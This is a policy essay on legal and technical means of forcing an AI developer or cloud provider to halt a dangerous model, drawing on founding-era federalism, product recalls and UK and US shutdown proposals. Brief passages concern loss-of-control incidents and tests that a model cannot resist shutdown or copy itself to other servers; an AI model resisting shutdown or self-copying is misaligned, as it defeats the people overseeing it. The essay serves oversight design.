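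A third objection is that officials rarely make requests with no threat behind them. When Jeffrey Kessler reminded companies in July that the Commerce Department had other tools, he was telling them what might follow a refusal. The Confederation Congress had no comparable threat. The Journal of the American Revolution's *Coercive Powers Amendment* (2015) describes an attempt to give Congress the power to coerce states that defaulted, but the states never granted it. A regulator that can threaten export controls, a privacy investigation or the loss of government contracts is clearly in a stronger position than Congress was.

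This is the strongest objection to the argument, because it means that a regulator without direct authority isn't necessarily powerless. But the threatened power has to exist, and the company has to believe that officials would use it, so anyone who relies on such threats has conceded that consent alone isn't enough. The remaining disagreement is about which power should back the request. A power created for this purpose can target the danger and give the company a way to appeal. Relying on a power created for something else requires no new law, but it may frighten companies into obeying requests that officials could not have justified in court.

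### Where a central body relies on other governments

The analogy to requisitions is much closer when a central regulator has to work through other public bodies. Suppose a federal agency could halt a model only by asking state attorneys general to act. A state with a large developer might worry about jobs and tax revenue and delay its investigation, while people in the other forty-nine states kept using the model. Siegel and Cooter (2010), in *Collective Action Federalism*, argue that Congress is the proper body to handle problems that spill over state boundaries in this way, such as contagious diseases. Aziz Huq, in *Does the logic of collective action explain federalism doctrine*, sees value in voluntary coalitions of states but accepts that they don't bind their members and that breaches may be costly to detect.

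The European Commission faces this problem with most AI systems, because it depends on national authorities to supervise them. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming these authorities. If a national authority neglects its duties, the Commission can take the member state to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose a fine. The Commission therefore has a stronger means of enforcement than Congress had, but such cases usually take years.

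A dispute over Meta's advertising shows that demands on national authorities can work when the law makes them binding. Ireland's data protection authority supervises Meta for the whole EU. In July 2023 Norway's authority, which takes part in the same system, judged that Meta was unlawfully using personal data for targeted advertising and temporarily banned the practice in Norway. It then asked the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit, for a wider ban. In late October the board instructed the Irish authority to impose one within two weeks. The Irish authority complied, almost four months after Norway first acted. That would be a long time to wait for a dangerous model to go offline.

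An international body that asked governments to halt models would resemble the old Congress most closely. Each government would weigh the request against its own economy and security, and would suspect the others of continuing in secret. A single country could defeat the halt by continuing to host the model. The only remedies for refusal would be sanctions or force, so enforcing a halt could lead to war between countries, much as Hamilton warned that enforcing requisitions would lead to war between the states.

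Hamilton saw nothing absurd in treaties between independent nations that had defined purposes and left no details to later discretion, although he noted that European governments had broken many such treaties almost as soon as they had signed them. His view suggests that governments would be more likely to keep an agreement that names particular triggers and measures than to obey a body that could demand any halt it thought wise.

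A government also has to be able to keep its promises to other countries. Madison recorded that American states had violated the country's treaties with Britain, France and Holland, and Congress could do little about it. A government that signed an agreement to halt dangerous models but could only ask its developers to comply would be in a similar position. It may therefore need direct authority over developers before other countries can trust its commitments.

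### American limits on using the states

In the United States, the lesson of the requisitions has become constitutional law. The Supreme Court holds that Congress may not "commandeer" the states by ordering them to carry out a federal programme. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Court struck down one provision of a statute that made states arrange for the disposal of radioactive waste. Under that provision, a state that failed to do so had to take ownership of the waste or pass laws that followed federal instructions. The Court reasoned that the framers had deliberately given Congress power over individuals instead of states. It also worried that voters would blame state officials for decisions made in Washington. It upheld the parts of the statute that offered states financial incentives.

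*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule to state and local officials. Congress had required local police chiefs to check the backgrounds of people buying handguns until a national system was ready, and the Court struck this down 5–4. Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that the framers had wanted to add a power over individuals without giving up the power to call on state officers. He warned that the ruling would encourage the federal government to build larger bureaucracies of its own.

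Under these cases, Congress could not require California's attorney general to order an AI developer to stop. It could let a federal agency give the order, or offer California money for its help. The cases protect states from federal commands but give developers no similar protection from orders addressed to them. Under American law, direct authority over developers is therefore the more straightforward route to a compulsory national halt.

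The federal government can still work with the states. The legal study *The Political Economy of Cooperative Federalism* argues on economic grounds that commandeering is unnecessary, because governments can bargain with one another. The Clean Air Act is the best-known example of a mixed arrangement. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on air pollutants, and each state writes a plan for meeting them. If a state doesn't produce an adequate plan, it can lose federal highway money, and the EPA must write a plan itself. The agency can also enforce approved plans directly against polluters.

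This solves the problem Hamilton identified, because a state can't defeat the national standard by doing nothing. States still do most of the regulatory work, and they have a reason to do it well because otherwise the federal government will write the plan for them. For ordinary pollution, though, the process can take years.

The Act has a faster procedure for emergencies. In November 1971, stagnant air trapped heavy pollution over Birmingham, Alabama. Local health officials asked factories to cut emissions, but the voluntary cuts were too small. The EPA then went to a federal judge, who ordered 23 companies to stop or reduce production. The order ended about a day later, when the weather changed. A comparable scheme for AI would leave routine supervision to companies or states and give a federal agency backup power to act against the developer.

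### The Anti-Federalist reply

The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution, thought direct power would make the national government too strong. A New Yorker writing as "Brutus" argued from October 1787 that a national government able to tax people directly, with laws and courts superior to those of the states, would gradually take over the states' revenue and then their functions. He wrote that people who hold power always try to increase it. The University of Louisville's *On Federalism and the Nature of the Union* describes this prediction, that the states would dissolve into a single nation, as the charge the Constitution's defenders had to answer.

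Hamilton replied that the states were more likely to encroach on the national government than the reverse. The University of Louisville's *On the Defects in the Articles of Confederation* explains that he expected people to stay closer to their state governments, which administered ordinary justice and protected life and property. Both men were partly right, since the federal government has grown far beyond anything Hamilton described to New York's voters, but the states still run most of the country's criminal justice, schools and policing.

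For AI, the lesser bodies would be state regulators and the companies themselves. An agency that can halt any model has influence over every developer, including those it never orders to stop. Companies might start asking for its approval before each release, and officials might use that influence to shape models' answers about politics. The emergency power would then have become a general licence requirement. Withholding direct authority doesn't remove this risk, since the June order raised the same worry under export law.

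Needing consent also has an advantage that Hamilton neglected. *The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation*, an article critical of the usual history, calls Congress's difficulty in raising money a benefit of the system. A central body that has to persuade others must explain what it wants and why. A regulator that needs a developer's agreement has a strong reason to show its evidence, and may discover that the evidence is weak. A statute can preserve some of this benefit by making the regulator give reasons and defend them in court, though a court may hear the case only after the model has gone offline.

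When Massachusetts ratified the Constitution in February 1788, it proposed a compromise. Congress would have to send the states a requisition before imposing a direct tax. If a state neglected or refused to pay, Congress could then collect the money itself, with 6% interest. Congress declined to adopt the proposal in 1789, but an AI statute could follow the same sequence, with a request to the developer first and an order only if it refuses. Interest would have compensated Congress for the delay, but nothing similar makes up for an attack that happens while a developer considers a request. The developer would therefore need a short deadline, and the regulator would need the power to skip the request in an emergency.

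## What recall and grounding powers in other industries show

Regulators in other industries regularly ask companies to withdraw dangerous products, and some can order a withdrawal if the company refuses. Their experience helps test the claim that companies comply with such requests only when the regulator could order them to.

### Persuasion with a sanction in reserve

The best-known defence of this claim is Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which used game theory and studies of regulation around the world to work out how to combine persuasion and punishment. They advise a regulator to cooperate as long as the company does, punish it if it cheats, and forgive it once it complies again. This gives well-meaning companies little reason to become defensive and keeps dishonest ones from exploiting the regulator's patience for long.

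Some scholars of regulation picture a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion is the wide base, followed by warning letters, fines and prosecution, with the loss of a licence at the top. Most disputes should end at the base because companies know that tougher measures come next. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, wrote that regulators can more easily "speak softly when they carry big sticks", but he also considered a range of lesser sanctions crucial.

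An example with invented numbers shows why the lesser sanctions matter. Suppose a company would lose $20 million by withdrawing a product. If it refuses, the regulator may close the whole business, at a cost to the company of $200 million. But officials rarely do anything so drastic, and the company puts the chance at 5%. Refusing costs it $10 million on average, so it refuses. If officials also had a $40 million sanction that they would use 60% of the time, refusing would cost $24 million on average from that sanction alone, and the company would withdraw the product.

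The main criticism of the theory is that escalating step by step takes time. *Consequences of Tit‑for‑Tat Enforcement* calls it arguably the most influential model of recent decades and explains that enforcement always begins at the bottom of the pyramid. That is reasonable for a factory with poor record-keeping but reckless for a product that could kill many people within days, where the regulator may have to start at the top.

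The theory also assumes that the regulator has the legal power to act, officials willing to use that power, and enough information to know when they should, though a regulator can have any one of these without the others.

### Food recalls in the United States

Until 2011, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally had to rely on voluntary recalls or go to court to remove contaminated food from sale, according to the FDA's *Fiscal Year 2018 Annual Report to Congress*. The Food Safety Modernization Act then gave it the power to order recalls of all the foods it regulates except infant formula, which an earlier law covered.

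The FDA can use its mandatory recall authority if there is a reasonable probability that a food is contaminated or mislabelled in certain ways and will cause serious harm or death. Under the procedure described in the FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority*, the agency must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. If the company refuses, the FDA can order it to stop distribution immediately. The company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within two days of the order. The FDA can require a recall only after offering that hearing.

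The FDA has issued only one such recall order, in April 2018, after Triangle Pharmanaturals refused to recall its capsules of the plant kratom when several samples tested positive for salmonella. Food Safety News' *Food recalls are a changing mix without being mandatory* (2021) counts three uses of the power, probably because it includes two cases from 2013 in which the FDA began the process but the companies recalled their products before it issued an order.

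Those two cases support Ayres and Braithwaite, but it's unclear why orders are so rare. The threat of one may usually be enough, most companies might have agreed anyway, or officials may be reluctant to use the power. Medical devices raise the same question. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, found that all 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 were voluntary. The FDA has used its power to order device recalls four times since 1990, according to 24x7's *GAO report finds FDA struggles meet medical device recall termination goals*.

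There seems to be no reliable comparison of how quickly voluntary food recalls happened before and after 2011. The FDA's *Food Safety Modernization Act Report Measures* states that a recall now occurs, on average, within four days of a problem being discovered. Auditors at the Office of Inspector General in the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), doubted a similar figure. Their report, *The Food and Drug Administration's Food-Recall Process* (2017), examined 30 recalls from 2012 to 2015 and found that companies took a median of 29 days, and an average of 57, to begin a recall after the FDA learned of a possible hazard. The FDA's own database gave an average of 33 days for the same recalls.

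The auditors chose recalls with signs of trouble, so their figures don't describe a typical recall. But they do show that the power to order a recall doesn't guarantee a fast one. One company took 303 days to recall a dietary supplement after the FDA warned that it was unlawful, and gave away samples for more than eight months during that time. The FDA took 343 days to finish evaluating the supplement's health risk, by which time the recall had already begun. The auditors warned that late evaluations limit the use of the recall power, because officials need to establish the danger before they can order a recall.

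### When the FDA chose not to order a recall

In March 2026 the FDA linked an outbreak of *E. coli* to raw cheddar from Raw Farm, a California dairy. By 15 March it had recommended a recall, and the company had declined. According to the FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of E. coli O157:H7* (2026), the agency had repeated its recommendation by 30 March and received no response. Raw Farm recalled the cheese on 2 April, under protest. Food Safety News' *Raw Farm recalls cheese linked to E. coli outbreak* (2026) puts the delay at 21 days, but the FDA's public record shows 18.

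The FDA had the power to order a recall at any point in those 18 days. It also had strong evidence from patients: all seven who could name a brand had consumed Raw Farm products. But its only positive cheese sample came from cheese that never reached shops, and the strain didn't match the outbreak. Raw Farm's founder said the company had 14,000 negative tests of its own.

Nine people fell ill and three went to hospital. The last known illness began on 20 February, before the FDA's public announcement, so there is no evidence that the company's refusal made anyone sick. But officials could not have known that in March.

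Henderson (2026), in *Raw Farm E. coli Outbreak Ends*, reports that members of Congress asked whether Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s relationship with the company had influenced the FDA's decision not to issue an order. Steven Mandernach, who heads an association of food and drug officials, called the decision "unusual". The FDA gave no reason for it, so outsiders can't tell whether the agency doubted its evidence or lacked the will to act on it.

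Companies have continued to refuse recalls. In October 2026, a smoked-fish company and a pet-food maker both declined to recall products, and the FDA responded with public warnings, according to Food Safety News' *FDA issues warning about cold smoked fish because of botulism risk* (2026) and *FDA issues another warning against Darwin's pet food* (2026). Even an order doesn't guarantee compliance. A month earlier, a Connecticut sauce maker refused to obey a state cease and desist order, according to Food Safety News' *Sauce company refuses to comply with cease and desist order* (2026).

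Meat inspectors at the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) seem to get quicker results, though they can't order recalls. They can withdraw from a plant, which then can't legally operate. In Feedstuffs' *Mandatory vs. voluntary recalls and FSMA*, a former FSIS insider writes that plants may argue for a few hours but then "move fast, or FSIS moves even faster to shut them down." This is one insider's view, but it suggests that regulators can get recalls without the power to order them, as long as they have another power that companies believe they will use.

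### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, faulty sensor readings led an automatic system to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already had the power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, because federal law lets it issue emergency safety orders that take effect at once. But China grounded the plane first, on 11 March 2019, and Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said its review had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded the plane on 13 March, and the FAA did so a few hours later, citing evidence from the crash site and new satellite data that showed similarities between the two flights that had crashed.

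The FAA already had worrying information about the plane before the second crash. It defended its delay in grounding the plane by saying that it had waited for data while other regulators acted on suspicion. This defence has some merit, since grounding an aircraft after every unexplained crash would disrupt travel for little benefit. But after the first crash, the FAA's own analysts had estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, according to a 2023 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, individual FAA engineers recommended a grounding, but officials chose to wait for more detailed data.

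The problem was therefore mainly how much proof officials demanded before acting. Nobody died in a 737 MAX during the three-day delay after the second crash, but the longer delay after the first crash led to deaths.

Foreign regulators made up for some of the FAA's hesitation. Each could close its own airspace without asking Boeing or the FAA, and by 13 March the United States was almost alone in letting the plane fly. The FAA's grounding order didn't need Boeing's consent either, because it bound the airlines that operated the planes. The same day, Boeing recommended grounding the worldwide fleet. The US grounding lasted 20 months, until the FAA had approved changes to the plane and to pilot training.

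The FAA acted faster in 2024 than it had in 2019. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 during a flight. The FAA grounded 171 planes the next day, before investigators had established the cause. The decision was easier because the damage was visible and inspections could find the fault, but the criticism of 2019 had probably also made officials more willing to act.

### Cruise's driverless cars

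Of these products, driverless cars are the most similar to AI models, since they run on AI software that their developer can update or switch off remotely. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which companies may run them on the state's roads, and can suspend a company's permit immediately if its cars endanger the public.

In August 2023, a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. The next day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the DMV's investigation. Cruise agreed at once to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect a company to comply with such a request when it knows that it could lose its permit.

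On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the company didn't mention the dragging, which officials learned about from another agency, and showed a video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV obtained the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video at the first meeting. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had meant to play the video and let regulators notice the dragging for themselves, and that poor internet connections had probably kept some regulators from seeing it properly.

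The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect, after finding that the cars were unsafe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV had the power to do this from the start, but for the first 11 days it lacked the most important evidence, which Cruise held. It then took another 11 days to act.

Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide. The company said it wanted to rebuild public trust. It was also under federal investigation, so the DMV's order was probably not the only reason. Still, the pause suggests that an order and cooperation can complement each other, because the company extended the halt to states where the DMV had no authority.

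### Peloton's treadmill

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had much weaker powers in its dispute with Peloton. The company's Tread+ treadmill could pull children, pets and objects under its rear, and a child had died. The CPSC can order a recall only after a formal administrative hearing, which can take years. It can go to court over an imminent hazard, but it normally has to negotiate. Even to warn the public about a named product, it must usually give the company 15 days to comment first, although it can shorten that period when public safety requires.

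On 17 April 2021 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission told households with small children or pets to stop using Peloton's treadmill, citing 39 incidents. Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and said customers could keep using it if they followed the safety instructions. On 5 May, by which time there were 72 reports, including 29 of injuries to children, Peloton agreed to recall about 125,000 treadmills. Its chief executive, John Foley, said the company had been wrong to resist.

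Officials in this case were willing to act, but they lacked a quick way to do so and learned of the danger late. The law requires companies to report such hazards immediately, but the CPSC later found that Peloton had received more than 150 reports of the problem before notifying the agency in March 2021. In 2023 Peloton agreed to pay a penalty of about $19 million for reporting late and for distributing some of the recalled machines. The penalty may encourage other companies to report sooner, but it came too late to affect the recall.

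### Whether a request needs an order behind it

Recall requests can work without an order behind them. Companies recalled food for decades before the FDA could order them to, and Peloton gave in to a public warning. The power to order a recall also doesn't guarantee quick compliance. Raw Farm and Peloton each held out for 18 days after the public announcement, even though Raw Farm faced an agency that could have ordered a recall and Peloton faced one that couldn't do so quickly.

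The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that requests work faster when a company expects harsher action if it refuses. The meat plants and Cruise's smaller fleet are examples but not proof, because the companies might have agreed without the threat. Raw Farm had less reason to worry, since the FDA had issued only one order in 15 years. Developers could likewise have less reason to worry about an AI regulator that never used its new power.

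Public warnings can partly replace orders, but they rely on customers to protect themselves. A parent who hears that a treadmill is dangerous can unplug it, but a hospital attacked by criminals using an AI model can't protect itself by stopping its own use of the model, because it isn't the customer.

The cases also show that a power to halt is of limited use without a duty to report, because officials who learn of a danger weeks late will act late. Cruise and Peloton both knew more than their regulators at the decisive moment, as did OpenAI when it took 30 days to tell Australia about the Medicare portal.

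### How AI models differ from cheese and aircraft

A developer can withdraw a hosted model within minutes, but a food company has to trace packages it has already sold. In one recall the HHS Office of Inspector General examined, three shops were still selling the product about 300 days after the recall notice. Legal delays therefore matter more for AI. A two-day wait for a hearing makes little difference to a recall that takes months, but nearly all the harm from a model that is helping attackers could happen in those two days. Developers can also restore a model quickly if the alarm turns out to be false. Raw Farm had no such option with the $1.5 million of cheese that the Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Response* (2026) reports it recalled. This is a reason to let officials halt a model on weaker evidence than they would need to destroy a product, and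 to hold the hearing afterwards.

The case for relying on a similar power over AI is weaker because models can be copied. The FAA could ground every 737 MAX in the United States because each plane needs a registration and an airport. A copy of a model's weights needs neither, and someone who has stolen or downloaded one can run it on rented computers abroad.

An AI model may also serve many industries. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, three American airlines lost the use of about 70 planes, so they cancelled flights and used other aircraft. Withdrawing a popular model could disrupt hospitals, banks and government offices at once, and no single regulator understands all of those uses. Officials may therefore hesitate even longer than the FAA did.

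It is also harder to prove that an AI model is dangerous. A laboratory can test a capsule for salmonella, and the company and officials will usually accept the result. There is no equally accepted test for whether a model is too dangerous to remain in use, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. The Raw Farm case suggests that without such a test, the company may cite its own results and officials theirs while the product stays on sale.

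## Carrying out a halt through the developer or the cloud provider

A regulator that wants an AI model taken offline will need a company to do it, just as the FAA needed airlines to park their planes when it grounded the 737 MAX. For a hosted model, that company can be the developer, which runs the service, or a cloud provider, which owns the machines.

### What the developer has to do

If a regulator orders the developer of the bookkeeper's assistant to suspend the model by midnight, closing the public service is the easy part. Staff can set the gateway, the program that checks customers' keys, to reject requests for the model, and most users lose access within minutes.

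The developer also has to change customers' keys so that they no longer give access to the suspended model. It should not cancel the keys outright, because customers would lose its other models too. Some customers don't use the developer's gateway and instead buy access through a cloud company's own platform, such as Amazon's Bedrock. There, the cloud company has to withdraw the model, even if the developer is willing to halt it.

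Agents are harder to stop. Closing the gateway cuts off the model that directs an agent, but programs the agent has already started may keep running, and any passwords it has obtained still work. Staff need to know which agents are active, which accounts they use and what they have started on other computers. An agent stopped halfway through updating a hospital's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished, so the developer might give harmless agents a few minutes to complete their current step. If an agent is breaking into computers, the developer should cut it off at once and repair the damage later.

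The developer should keep the weights, because without them it could neither restore the service nor investigate the fault. But if the weights stay in ordinary storage, employees can still use the model internally. A halt order therefore has to specify who may load the weights and for what purpose, such as testing a repair.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* would require large developers to build many of these abilities before an emergency. According to Anadolu, the required abilities include refusing new requests, restricting users' access, blocking suspicious accounts, disabling individual capabilities and reducing a model's computing power. After receiving an order, the developer would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify affected users where possible, and confirm to the government that it had complied.

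Practice would probably help as much as the tools. In June Anthropic took more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived to switch off two models, presumably spending some of that time deciding how to respond. In September OpenAI's training run failed to stop automatically when it should have. Regular drills would reveal such failures before an emergency and show whether officials could reach someone at night who has the authority to act.

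### Why an order is not a switch

Under most proposals, the developer still carries out the halt. Direct authority gives the developer a legal duty to comply and a penalty for ignoring it, but officials cannot halt the deployment themselves. This is partly a sensible precaution, because a government switch would need a permanent connection to the developer's systems, and an attacker who gained control of the switch could take down a service that millions of people use. Officials would also know less than the developer about what else would fail if the service stopped.

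An order to halt works only if the company is willing and able to obey. A large daily fine may persuade a developer that refuses, but it can't help one that has lost control of its system. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* argues that containing such an incident requires advances in technical safety research, and that companies' safety frameworks set no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. In a loss of control incident, a cloud provider could be useful even if the developer cooperates fully, because the provider can disconnect the machines from outside.

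Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest configuring large groups of chips so that they can be shut down remotely or shut down automatically when they exceed a set limit. They designed the plan to prevent dangerous training runs, so it would need adapting to halt a model already in use. They acknowledge that some of their mechanisms, especially those that modify hardware, aren't ready to deploy.

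### Proving that the model has stopped

A developer's own confirmation that it has halted a model is weak evidence, since the developer may be mistaken or have an interest in appearing compliant. Officials can check the public service by sending it requests from ordinary accounts. Internal use is harder to check, because they would need records of which machines had loaded the weights and someone able to tell whether those records were complete. According to Anadolu, the *AI Kill Switch Act* would let them use audits, operational data, on-site inspections and other forensic reviews.

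A cloud provider's records offer a partly independent check on a halt. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could measure how much computing a large customer uses and could probably tell training from inference. But these figures may not show whether a halt has worked. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips, with 60,000 running its new model and 40,000 running an older one. It suspends the new model and moves all its users to the older one, which needs half as many chips for the same work. The developer's total use falls to 70,000 chips. The total would also fall to 70,000 if a faulty shutdown left the new model answering half its usual requests and returning an error message for the rest.

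Officials would therefore have to compare the provider's figures with the developer's records. Confidential computing, which protects a customer's data even from the company whose machines process it, may eventually make this easier. Heim and colleagues think that, with further research, it could let developers prove details about what they run without revealing the code or data. A regulator could then check which models were running on machines that use confidential computing, but not on others.

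### Keeping essential services running

The *AI Kill Switch Act* would let officials require a developer to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier model. This protects the public only if the backup has enough spare capacity. Suppose the suspended model normally handles 100 million requests a day, including 8 million from hospitals, emergency services and utilities, and the older model can take on 30 million more. That is enough for all the essential users, but if the older model accepts requests at random, only 30% get through, and essential users lose 5.6 million of their 8 million requests. The developer can later run the older model on the machines freed by the suspension, but that takes time, so it needs a list of priority customers before the emergency.

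An older model may have the same fault, so a hospital that depends on AI should have a second supplier, preferably one that uses a different cloud provider. It should test its software with that supplier's model in advance. For some tasks, the backup will be staff working by telephone and on paper.

Arranging for extra suppliers costs money, and Maldonado calls such precautions "a real tax on productivity". But if hospitals can switch to another supplier's model within minutes, a halt does less harm and officials have less reason to hesitate. A developer also loses one of its better arguments for refusing, which is that the public can't manage without its product.

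How much warning users should get depends on the danger. A day's notice would give a hospital time to change suppliers, but it would also give criminals another day to use the same model. When there is no time for notice, the developer can at least send an error message that signals customers' software to switch to the backup.

### What a cloud provider can see and cut off

*Governing Through the Cloud* builds on earlier proposals that cloud providers verify their customers' identities. It proposes four ways providers could help enforce AI rules: protecting models from theft, keeping records of customers' computing, checking whether customers follow the rules, and restricting customers that don't. Intermediaries in other industries already have similar roles. Banks must identify their customers and act against illicit payments, and airlines must verify passengers' identities and sometimes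 deny them boarding.

Heim and colleagues assessed what providers could do in 2024:

| Task | Feasibility | Use in a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming who a large customer is | Likely feasible with a rigorous process | Shows which company an order should name |
| Telling large-scale training from inference | Likely feasible | Shows what kind of work continues |
| Measuring a customer's computing | Feasible | Shows whether activity has fallen |
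| Identifying particular code or data | Not possible without inspecting them | Would show which model is running |
| Closing an account | Highly feasible | Stops everything the customer runs there |
| Stopping one model | Not possible without inspecting code or data | Would spare the customer's other services |

Closing a developer's cloud account would take down both the suspended model and the older model meant to replace it, and perhaps the developer's systems for monitoring agents and notifying users. The provider could reduce the developer's computing power instead, but if it didn't know what each machine was doing, it might slow the harmless models as much as the dangerous one. An order to close an account should also require the provider to preserve the stored data, since investigators will need it.

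Singling out one model is easier when a cloud company sells access to it by name on its own platform, because the company knows which model it is offering and can withdraw that one alone. The assessment in *Governing Through the Cloud* concerns a different case, in which customers rent machines and decide for themselves what to run on them.

A cloud provider already has physical control of the machines it rents out, and its main problem is not knowing which of them run which model. A developer could be required to give its provider this list in advance and to update it automatically whenever it changed. The provider could then disconnect only the machines running the model to be halted. Officials would have to check the list from time to time, because a provider that relied on a wrong entry might shut down a hospital's backup and leave the dangerous model running.

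California may adopt similar plans. In late 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom presented a state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, whose main proposal is an emergency power to order dangerous models offline. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, developers would have to prepare containment plans with cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent technical bodies would periodically test the plans and check that a model couldn't resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The developer would be first responsible for containing a fault, and the state would step in only if the danger was grave and the developer failed or refused to act.

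### The American rule on identifying customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. The rule would also have let the department restrict or prohibit accounts for particular foreign customers, in effect allowing it to issue intermediary orders.

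The proposal rested partly on the Biden executive order that President Trump later revoked. It also rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so the revocation left part of its legal basis in place. Even so, the department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule.

The rule would have done little to help officials halt a leading American model, because it covered only foreign customers and officials already know that OpenAI and Anthropic rent computers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend identity checks to domestic customers whose computing reached frontier levels. Officials can't order a provider to close an account they don't know exists, so these checks would be more useful against a little-known developer or someone running a stolen model on rented machines.

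### Britain's data-centre amendment

In Britain, some MPs have proposed letting ministers shut down whole data centres that host dangerous AI, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward the idea as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs supported it, along with an independent.

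UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let ministers make regulations allowing the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that data centres use or deploy. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had suffered a security or operational failure, that an AI system had caused or contributed to it, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. The power might not cover a model that taught people how to make biological weapons, because that could happen without a network failing.

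Data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply, keep a secure channel open to the government and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they could not resume operations until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The Secretary of State would have to explain the decision to Parliament within seven days, and operators could go to the High Court, which could cancel requirements or order compensation.

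Unlike most proposals, the amendment would allow officials to switch systems off themselves. The regulations could let them close premises or turn off systems if they reasonably believed that an operator was breaking the preparatory rules or was about to. The amendment makes it an offence to neglect the preparations but not, expressly, to disobey the shutdown direction, so ministers would presumably have to deal with disobedience in the regulations.

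The House of Commons debated the amendment alongside many others on 16 June 2026, four days after the American order against Fable 5. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments MPs voted on that day, and Sobel's isn't among them. The Commons then passed the bill without his clause.

Three members of the House of Lords revived the idea. Their version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), covers developers as well as data centres, because it also imposes the duties on "AI providers", meaning anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale. It adds a prison term of up to two years for neglecting the preparations. One of the three, Lord Clement-Jones, separately proposed letting the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, make companies suspend frontier systems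 that failed its safety standards.

A Grand Committee of the Lords can't hold votes, so members usually withdraw contested amendments and may bring them back later. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) starts at Clause 37, so the committee had evidently moved past the shutdown clause, which would have followed Clause 29. Unless the committee accepted it unanimously, which is unlikely for such a far-reaching power, the clause would still have been a proposal after that stage.

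Ministers may get a related power anyway under clause 43 of the bill, which would let them give directions to regulated companies on national security grounds. The bill would also bring large data centres under regulation. In February a Liberal Democrat MP, David Chadwick, proposed adding a power to make companies "remove, disable or modify hardware, software or other facilities", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026). His proposal suggests he doubted whether the clause already covered switching equipment off.

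Shutting a data centre would be cruder than closing one customer's account, because it would also cut off unrelated customers in the same building, some of which might well be public bodies. During the June debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the Labour MP Chi Onwurah cited an estimate that Amazon and Microsoft hold 70% to 80% of Britain's public cloud market. She added that the government doesn't track its own dependence on them. A minister would therefore have few companies to contact, but nobody could say with confidence which public services would fail.

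The shutdown might also fail to stop people in Britain from using the model, because it could be running in Ireland or Virginia, where a British minister can't close a data centre. For a model hosted abroad, the Lords' addition of AI providers matters more than the power over data centres, because it would cover any developer that offers a model widely in Britain. Enforcing it would still be difficult if the company had no staff or assets there.

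### Asking a provider and ordering one

If officials ask a cloud provider to cut off a developer, the provider has to weigh the request against its contract with the developer, who could sue if cut off without good grounds. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers add AI safety conditions to their terms of service, which would give them a contractual reason to act without an official order.

In December 2010, Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing leaked American diplomatic cables, after staff of Senator Joe Lieberman asked the company about the site. Amazon denied that the inquiry was the reason and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. Because the approach was informal, WikiLeaks had no official decision to challenge, and the public couldn't tell how much the senator had influenced Amazon.

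An order to the provider avoids some of these problems. It identifies who made the decision and why, and the developer can contest it in court. A statute can also protect providers from breach-of-contract suits when they obey. Officials should usually order the developer to act first, since it can suspend one model and keep the backup running. They could warn the provider at the same time and order it to act only if the developer missed the deadline or had lost control.

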